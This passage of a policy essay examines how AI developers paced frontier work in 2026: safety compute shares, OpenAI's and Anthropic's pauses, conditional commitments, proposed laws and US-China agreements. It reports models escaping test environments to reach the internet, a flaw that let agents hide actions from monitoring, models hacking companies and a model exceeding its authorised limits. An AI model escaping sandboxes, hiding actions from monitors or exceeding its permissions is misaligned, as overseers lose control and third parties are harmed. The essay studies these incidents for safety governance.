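| 5 percent (the starting share) | 1 | 36 percent |
| 10 percent | 1.21 | 29 percent |
| 15 percent | 1.37 | 24 percent |
| 18 percent (a third of research compute) | 1.46 | 22 percent |
| 20 percent | 1.5 | 21 percent |

The last column is useful only for comparing shares, because the yield was not measured. Most of the benefit comes from the first few percentage points, and quadrupling the share makes research only 50% faster.

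The source of the compute also matters. If the company raises its safety share from 5 to 20 percent by taking compute from customers, its next model arrives on time, but if it takes the 15 points from capability research, that research slows by about 16 percent. Two companies could therefore report the same safety share but affect the pace of AI very differently.

### OpenAI's pauses

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, disclosed that the company could not rule out that its coming Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking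 ability in its safety framework.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and restarted it on 28 August. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety, and noted that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the Critical level.

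OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during the pause, partly to test its safeguards. It moved safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems first, while many other Astra workloads had to wait. This is a sensible way to divide scarce secure computing, because it delays capability research more than the safety research that the pause is meant to allow time for. OpenAI said that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify them. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

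The next pause followed within weeks. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them internally with tools. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their test environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, with internet access blocked.

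Eleven days were enough to find and close serious gaps, but a review published by METR and Redwood Research on 22 October described other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified those fixes.

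GPT-6.1 Astra was due for public release in October. OpenAI stopped the rollout on 28 September because its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI was still holding the model back when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. There it also reported that it now requires safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and that this has slowed its releases.

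OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 to customers. That protected them from its faults, but the company went on to a more advanced version. By the end of November, it had rated that version, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for its ability to help AI improve itself, according to Diario TI.

### Anthropic's delay and reassignments

Anthropic's longest delay of the year was to Mythos, a finished model that the company considered too dangerous for the public because of its hacking ability. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

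When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic saw no need for one, claiming that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by 31 August Anthropic had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Fortune (2026) described the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

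On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if the work was not good enough by January. Anthropic had already told prospective investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market filing of 26 October.

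The staff changes may matter more than the dates. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed to these moves as a further sacrifice that the headlines about a delay had left out.

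Moving a capability researcher to safety work also takes someone out of the race. Reassigned staff are harder to switch back than computing power, particularly if their team leaders move with them. But a hundred people would be 10 percent of a technical staff of 1,000 and only 2 percent of a staff of 5,000. Some researchers will need months to become useful in an unfamiliar field, so six weeks is too short to judge the result.

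Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and alignment research is exempt. The company presents the wait as an experiment, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants by law. If a company trained such a model every three months, its capability researchers would lack the newest one about 15 percent of the time. They could still use the previous model, so their work would slow by less than 15 percent.

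Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports two more measures. Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and it recently paused the general release of new ones until it is better at detecting misuse. The pause came after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

METR's finding allows a rough estimate of the progress lost by delaying pretraining. If Anthropic's models improve twice as fast as before, six weeks now brings as much progress as about twelve weeks did earlier, or between 8 and 18 weeks using METR's range. This is an upper limit on the loss, because the company can keep improving its existing models during the delay.

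### What the other laboratories did

Google kept releasing models through the autumn, with the last of four Gemini 4 releases on 18 November. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, according to Freedom Bunker. On 18 September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability.

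Meta's record is mixed. One of its Muse models hacked another company during a security test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* presented Meta as speeding up while OpenAI slowed down. The next month, ETV Bharat reported that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

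SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, six days before OpenAI announced its pause. Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay without announcing a delay of his own. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had no assurance that the weeks they gave up would slow frontier AI development as a whole.

### Six weeks now or later

Suppose a developer believes it is 12 weeks ahead of its nearest rival. It can spend six of those weeks on safety research before training its next model, or train that model on schedule and save the six weeks for the model after it. In both cases it keeps the other six weeks in reserve.

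In this invented example, the next model carries a 2 percent step risk and the later model a 20 percent step risk. Six weeks of research now removes a tenth of both, which is close to what Gan's fitted yield implies. Research done later can protect only against the later model. Waiting also adds risk, because the models already in use may cause a catastrophe in the meantime. This added risk is 0.1 percentage points with today's model and 0.5 points once the next, stronger one is in use. The table shows how many percentage points of risk the six weeks remove after subtracting this added risk. The calculation adds the risks together.

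| Situation | Spend the weeks now | Save them |
|---|---|---|
| Research is equally productive later, and all findings carry over | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Half of what researchers learn now does not apply to the later model | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Research is twice as productive with the stronger model | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Research is twice as productive, but the next model is already as dangerous as the later one | 3.9 | 3.5 |

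Spending the weeks now is better when the findings will stay useful, because they then protect against two models instead of one, or when the next step is very dangerous. Saving them is better when today's models are poor guides to later ones, or when researchers will learn much more from a stronger model.

However, a developer can lose its lead while saving it. In the third row, saving the weeks is worth 3.5 points only if they still exist when the developer needs them. If the chance of that is below 60 percent, the developer should use them now. The chance could realistically be that low, because the American laboratories are usually only a few months apart.

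The developer could also overestimate its lead. If the lead is really four weeks and it spends six, its rival catches up after the fourth week and may train its own next model during the last two. Those two weeks still make the developer's model safer, but they no longer delay the most capable AI in the world. The developer is then two weeks behind, with no lead left for the more dangerous step. If it had saved its lead, it would have had at most four weeks to spend later.

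This is a reason to spend a lead in short blocks. The developer could commit two weeks, look for signs of the rival's progress, and then decide about the next two. It should plan around the low end of its estimate of the lead, because the rival's best model may still be secret. If the rival catches up anyway, the developer can offer it the safety findings, so the delay may still make the rival's model safer. Losing the lead is also much less harmful if the rival is willing to slow down once the two are level, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

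How much a six-week delay can achieve depends on the work done in that time. At Gan's fitted yield, it would remove about 11 percent of later danger, or about 23 percent if the company also moved all its research compute to safety for those weeks. At the rate McAleese guessed in 2022, it would remove about 0.3 percent. Short delays suit tasks with a clear end, such as finding and repairing security flaws. They are a poor fit for learning whether a model is hiding its aims, because nobody knows how long that will take.

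### How allocation goes wrong

People with safety in their job titles may spend much of their time on work that the company would want done anyway. The work of Anthropic's new security staff, for example, is hard to classify. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters. These measures make it harder for a criminal or a foreign government to steal a dangerous model, but they also protect trade secrets. Better detection of misuse makes customers safer, and it will also let Anthropic resume releasing frontier models.

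This work is still useful, but including all of it in the safety share overstates how much the company has given up. Managers could separately count the work that the company wouldn't do for commercial benefit alone. This would often include research into whether a model hides its aims. Such work is also the easiest to cut when a launch is late, because no customer is waiting for it.

A pause can also fail to cover the activity that creates the danger. The two-week pause that OpenAI announced in August covered models intended for deployment, but the model that reached the internet in September was a research model. OpenAI had also tightened its controls on research in August, so the scope of the pause was probably not the only cause. But the July and September incidents both began inside the company with models that no customer could use. A developer worried about such incidents has to restrict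 the training, testing and internal use of its strongest models, even if that disrupts its research more than delaying a launch would.

Anthropic's measures have a similar gap. Postponing pretraining delays a future model, but the company's staff keep using existing ones. The 14-day wait restricts a new model as soon as it is ready, but only for one kind of research. During those two weeks, safety researchers will be the people most exposed to its unknown faults. That is acceptable if they are studying the model, but much riskier if they rely on it to design the safeguards for its successor.

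A company can also use up its lead too early. Anthropic gave up part of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos in the spring, and by November Amodei considered even six weeks a large sacrifice. The spring delay helped American companies by giving them time to repair their software before a strong hacking tool became widely available. But Amodei says the most dangerous period is now, when AI is close to building its own successors. Anthropic could not have saved those months for later, because its rivals were improving throughout, but it could have used more of them for research on Mythos itself, and delayed the training of a successor as well as the release of Mythos.

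## Turn the priority into rules that hold

Anthropic's six-week delay was voluntary, so the company could end it at any time. A promise made in advance is supposed to prevent that, because managers make it before they know how hard it will be to keep. But AI companies have weakened several safety promises as competition grew, so some people in the industry now want rules that no company can change by itself.

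### What a conditional commitment has to settle

A conditional commitment needs a trigger, a test for it, an action to take when it occurs, and someone to judge whether it has occurred. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon until its safeguards block requests for that help. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on the promise, since it restricts the company little if the danger never appears.

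A rule's wording matters most when a test leaves doubt. Suppose that one new model in ten has the dangerous ability, and that a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 20 percent of the harmless ones. A model that passes still has a 2.7 percent chance of being dangerous. A rule that only forbids releasing models that fail would let the company release it, while a rule that requires the company to show that the chance is below 1 percent would require more testing. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would lower the chance to 0.7 percent.

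### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It assigned models to AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each level set standards for preventing theft and misuse. If its models grew more capable faster than it could meet those standards, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until it caught up. Even in this version, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

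The October 2024 revision covered a more ordinary case, in which another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because it would be adding little to the total risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company applied its third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by some of its own employees. A company that writes its own standard can comply by lowering the standard instead of improving its security.

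In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now relies on safety roadmaps, which set out its planned work, and on risk reports about its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping model training while its competitors raced ahead.

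Amodei estimates that the leading American laboratories are usually at most a few months apart, so Anthropic could nearly always say that its lead is too small to justify a pause. Yet nine months after dropping the promise, it postponed its next model even though no incident had forced it to. Companies can be more careful than their rules require, but they can also stop at any time. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's current measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

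### Exceptions for reckless rivals

OpenAI added a similar exception, with conditions, to its safety framework in April 2025. Before relaxing its requirements, the company must judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

There is a reasonable case for such exceptions. If customers can already get an equally dangerous model elsewhere, a company that holds its own back loses revenue and influence without making anyone much safer. Exceptions can also make promises more honest. If a company would break an absolute promise under pressure, outsiders are better off knowing in advance when that would happen.

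But this reasoning applies much better to misuse than to loss of control. A terrorist needs only one helpful model, so a second adds little danger, but each company that trains a powerful model it doesn't understand adds a separate risk. If two such models each independently have a 10 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19 percent. The second company nearly doubles the danger, even though the first was already taking the same risk.

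One company's use of an exception can also lead others to use theirs. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second may lower its own to just above that level, and a third may then follow the second. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its rival does not prevent this, because safeguards can be stricter than a reckless company's and still be far too weak. A company that expects its rivals to use their exceptions also has less reason not to use its own. An exception would avoid most of these problems if it applied only to misuse, required an outsider's approval and expired after a fixed time.

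### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a way for companies to stop at the same time in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outsiders working for them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
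4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

The pause covers only work related to the danger. Rivals pause that work too, so reporting a problem does not make a company fall behind them.

The third step might have helped in 2026. Anthropic's and Google's models carried out break-ins that spring, but the companies disclosed them only in July and September. If the companies had noticed the break-ins at the time and told their competitors, OpenAI would have had a reason to check its own test environments before the July attack on Hugging Face.

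Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, let a single auditor test all their models, or have a legal duty to test and pause. The voluntary version gives a company a reason to test less thoroughly, since a failed test stops its own work as well as everyone else's. A shared auditor would remove much of that incentive. But any private agreement among competitors to stop work may break antitrust law, so the legal duty is the safest version for companies that want to take part.

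Pausing together also requires ways to check that everyone has stopped. The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the government to help develop such tools, but did not commit the signatories or their employers to slowing down. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic concluded in June that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree. The article describes this as an extremely complex form of arms control.

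### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants a law that would apply to every frontier company in the United States. In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared AI and politics to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings*, who try to hurry a tree-like creature that takes a day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he already wanted mandatory testing then, and thought that stricter rules might become necessary. His November essay has five principles:

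- Companies would assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block release, internal use or training if the risk was unacceptable.
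- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
- Regulators could block models above certain levels of capability if safeguards had not improved to match.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion article that summarises the plan, adds that companies would share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing them. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process before blocking a model. Amodei would let a qualified agency set the capability thresholds, and he suggests no values for them.

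The waiting period is the most concrete of the five. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A qualified agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he thinks even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

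Even if a model could eventually build its successor in almost no time, a 60-day wait would limit a company to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to four. Anthropic's 14-day rule would allow 26. A 60- or 90-day wait would therefore rule out the weekly or daily jumps in ability that the Institute for Progress considers in its worst case.

It would do much less to slow today's development. If a company now takes four months to build each major model, a wait of two or three months would delay it little, because its engineers can use the previous model to prepare the next one during the wait. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI makes this objection in a Common Dreams report, saying that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

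The wait may also have a loophole. It applies only to a model that is much more capable than earlier ones, so a company could train a series of slightly better models without triggering it. Regulators could close the loophole by comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

### OpenAI's threshold

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed two principles for standards that AI developers would agree on. The first is a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and this limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does, because stronger models have become harder to monitor.

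To measure capability, OpenAI would use perplexity together with other tests. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, explains the idea. He is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he argues that most of what a model can do comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well it does this. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and if p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually followed, then

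log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

A perfect predictor would score 0. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the score of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, while skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged. If OpenAI uses the formula above with natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose only from 37 percent to a little over 45 percent. Small changes in the score can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can do.

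A company could stay under a limit on computing power and still build ever stronger models by using compute more efficiently. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency gains, according to a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Measuring perplexity has an advantage over a compute limit because the models' scores would reflect at least part of this improvement.

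Mint's *Explained* describes four problems with perplexity that Pachocki concedes. Companies use different training and test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It misses progress made after pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

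The most serious problem with using perplexity as a safety limit is that it can miss progress. A company could stop pretraining just short of the threshold, then use reinforcement learning to make the model far more capable without changing its perplexity score. OpenAI's other tests would have to catch this, so perplexity can't be the only limit.

The unknown minimum makes it hard to decide where the limit should be. Suppose a model's score falls from 0.8 to 0.75. If the lowest possible score is 0.7, the model has eliminated half of its avoidable error. If the lowest possible score is 0.5, it has eliminated only a sixth. Regulators would not know which of these advances they had permitted.

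The milestone for going past the first limit is also vague. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki has in mind something like a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He does not specify how to measure that milestone or who would verify it. He thinks AI could help bring fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, which would leave little time to settle these questions.

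### Who decides and what a breach costs

Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common scale. Both he and OpenAI want companies to show better safety before they pass a threshold, but Diario TI notes that OpenAI relies on an agreement between laboratories to enforce this, while Amodei wants a law. The table compares these proposals with the other schemes, including the accord Trump signed with six technology companies in September.

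| Scheme | Who decides | What they measure | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Anthropic | Risk from its models and its lead over rivals | Damage to its reputation |
| Coordinated pausing with a shared auditor | The auditor, under an agreement | Dangerous capabilities | Whatever the agreement provides |
| Amodei's proposed law | A government agency | Capability compared with safeguards | The government can block training, internal use or release |
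| OpenAI's principles | Laboratories, by agreement | Perplexity, other tests and ease of monitoring | Not stated |
| White House accord | Companies and their auditors | Internal controls | No legal penalty |

*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) explains why the last column matters. Amodei compares independent evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf thinks evaluators who can only report what they find would change little.

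The more a company gains by breaking a rule, the larger the penalty must be. If a month's delay would cost a company $500 million and regulators catch half of all violations, a fine has to exceed $1 billion to make the violation unprofitable. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The power to block a model is a much stronger deterrent because it takes away the gain. It works only if regulators discover the violation in time, which is especially hard when a company uses the model only internally.

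SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding, and Zvi points out that Anthropic responded by writing a separate compliance framework for the law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that any company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much, and he doesn't know how to specify one that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. A legislature that wants more than formal compliance would therefore have to set the standards itself or give that job to an agency.

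### Plan A and the response to cheating

A national law leaves foreign developers free to continue. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* addresses this with an agreement between the United States and China. According to Gan's summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, continue development until 2035, pause when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. On these dates the pause lasts five years, not the couple of years that Semafor reported.

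Both countries would have to accept extensive inspection. Each would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Companies could run training only in audited clusters, and both sides would make their research transparent. For the United States, this would mean letting a rival learn about its most valuable industry. China would have to stop while it was probably still behind, and Salib expects it to refuse.

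Rivals have reached difficult agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arms, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Gan notes that these agreements relied on terms the parties could check. An AI agreement also has to leave each side enough time to respond if it catches the other cheating.

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. This learning accounts for 81 percent of its progress at first, but there is less to copy as the gap narrows. If the leader stops completely, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, not six.

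Suppose that both countries pause but keep adding chips. Compute doubles every six months, so the later a follower secretly resumes development, the faster it can catch up. After two years, it could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. The leader would then have less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme, so inspectors would have to monitor more closely. Gan finds that a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

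The two countries can still cooperate as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this holds until the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matched safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 |
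| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | None |

All of these periods are much shorter than Plan A's 60-month pause. The figures can't be used to predict how long that pause would last, because they depend on values Gan assumed for each country and the example starts with weaker AI than Plan A would have in 2035. But they do show that compute growth is a serious problem. At Gan's rate, each country's compute would grow about a thousandfold in five years. Limiting chip production would slow this growth, and in the model a follower with constant compute would not get faster at catching up.

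The cost of monitoring may also be higher than Gan assumes. Gan's estimate includes the resources that inspections use but not the damage to security when inspectors learn a country's secrets. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency it requires can threaten security. In the example, doubling the cost rules out cooperation entirely, so including this damage could change the result. An agreement would be much easier to reach if inspectors could confirm that a cluster was idle without seeing anything else.

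Even a good agreement might not form, because both sides racing is also an equilibrium in the model. Gan also warns against slowing down alone. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly limit on risk or a rule that only older models may do AI research lowers the chance of catastrophe in the leading country but raises it for the world. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of takeoff, when the follower can catch up and have very capable AI too. Amodei's wait is a much milder version of the rule about older models, so its effect would be smaller, but regulators should consider this risk before extending the wait.

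So far, the United States and China have taken only small steps towards such an agreement. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help prevent an accident from turning into a conflict, but it gives neither country a way to check what the other is building.

### The case for a ban

Some critics think even slower development of superintelligence is far too dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders said people racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

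Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project give a more technical reason to distrust Amodei's plan. They argue that regulators can't safely judge models one at a time, because scientists don't know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. Companies could then continue dangerous work with official approval, which the researchers call "safety-washing".

The seriousness of this objection depends on who has the burden of proof. If an agency must show that a model's risk is unacceptable before blocking it, poor tests will let dangerous models through. If the company must instead show that its model is safe, nearly every model will be blocked because the tests are too poor to show it, which would amount to a ban on the most advanced models. Amodei's summary of his second principle does not settle who has the burden. A law based on it should state what happens when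 the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be for the strongest models.

Legislators writing a ban would have to define the point at which AI surpasses human abilities, which is hard because today's models already exceed people at some tasks and fail at others. A permanent ban would still apply if researchers later learned to build such systems safely, and an American ban would not stop China. Amodei rejects a pause partly for that reason. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, since Amodei's argument about authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

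The bill's pause deserves more attention than it gets. Companies can now keep developing AI while Congress fails to agree, so delay benefits anyone who dislikes regulation. The bill would stop development until Congress acted, which would give AI companies a strong reason to help write workable rules quickly, but would also give opponents of AI a reason to block those rules.

### Incumbents and regulators

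Other critics fear that regulation would mainly protect the companies that ask for it. Scientific American notes that Anthropic's call in June for the ability to pause came days after it confidentially filed to go public. Some sceptics saw the call as a business strategy.

After the November essay, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, claimed that Anthropic's lobbyists want the rules to apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion article. Frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. Sacks says that a start-up that adapted an open model at the 10²⁵ level would then face the same rules as Anthropic.

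If Sacks describes the lobbying correctly, it conflicts with Amodei's statement that a law should cover only frontier companies. But the threshold alone does not show an intention to harm competitors, because the European Union's AI Act uses the same one to identify models that may pose systemic risks. A federal law could also protect small companies without a higher threshold if it reserved its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as SB 53 does.

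Hot Air says that the evaluators would be a problem because many people in AI safety have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. The article does not show that any evaluator has favoured the company. Still, no company should choose who decides whether its own or its competitors' models may proceed. A government agency could select and pay the evaluators and publish their interests.

An agency official with the power to stop a company's training could use it to punish critics or help a favoured competitor. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. A defined process would limit such abuse if it required the agency to publish its reasons and let companies appeal to a court. Appeals take time, so a law has to say whether the company may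 continue training while it waits. If it may, the power to block would be weak when speed matters.

### What Washington has agreed to

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company that breaks a voluntary commitment can endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

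Congress has done less. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled because most Republicans have followed Trump in resisting legal limits on AI. Democratic leaders, whose party takes control of both houses in January, have called for a bill, but Trump could veto it.

One of the main disputes will be whether a federal law replaces state laws. Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Zvi agrees on both points. Lawsuits are useful for ordinary harms but a weak deterrent against a catastrophe, because a company could not pay for the damage and there might be no court left to hear the case.

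Anthropic's lobbying has not matched that position. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the only federal bill the company had promoted was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. That standard would do little to prevent loss of control, because the model might already be beyond anyone's control by the time the harm was clearly imminent.

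Bullock thinks Amodei's essay is very good but expects Anthropic to go on opposing strong laws. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of his plan as possible one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests finding out who is right by writing the bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

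## Judge whether the strategy is working

The catastrophe that a safety-first developer wants to prevent can happen at most once. If it hasn't happened, the strategy may have worked, but the danger may also have been small or the developer lucky. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that the strategy was safe.

Suppose a policy carries either a 5 percent or a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and an observer at first finds both equally likely. If no catastrophe follows, the observer should raise the probability that the risk was 5 percent from 50 to only 56 percent. A company whose models carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe every month would have a 29 percent chance of getting through two years without one.

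Some records also look clean because nobody has found the problem yet. Zvi points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training. The company noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face.

It helps to ask separately whether the strategy was a sound choice given what the developer knew, whether the developer followed it, and whether it lowered the risk. A developer can choose a sound strategy and then not follow it, or follow it without lowering the risk.

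### Whether the choice was sound

A regret table compares options when nobody knows which situation they are in. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option in the same situation. The survival chances in the table below are illustrative rather than measured, and they build on the AI Futures Project's supposition that full speed carries a 75 percent risk. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

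| Situation | Survival at full speed | Survival when paced | Regret of full speed | Regret of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is low | 95 | 93 | 0 | 2 |
| Time helps | 25 | 59 | 34 | 0 |
| Rivals do not slow down | 25 | 20 | 0 | 5 |

The largest regret is 34 points for full speed and 5 for pacing, so a developer that wants to avoid the worst mistake should choose pacing. But this method doesn't account for how likely each situation is. If the developer gives the three situations probabilities of 50, 10 and 40 percent, the average chance of survival is 60.4 percent with pacing and 60 percent at full speed.

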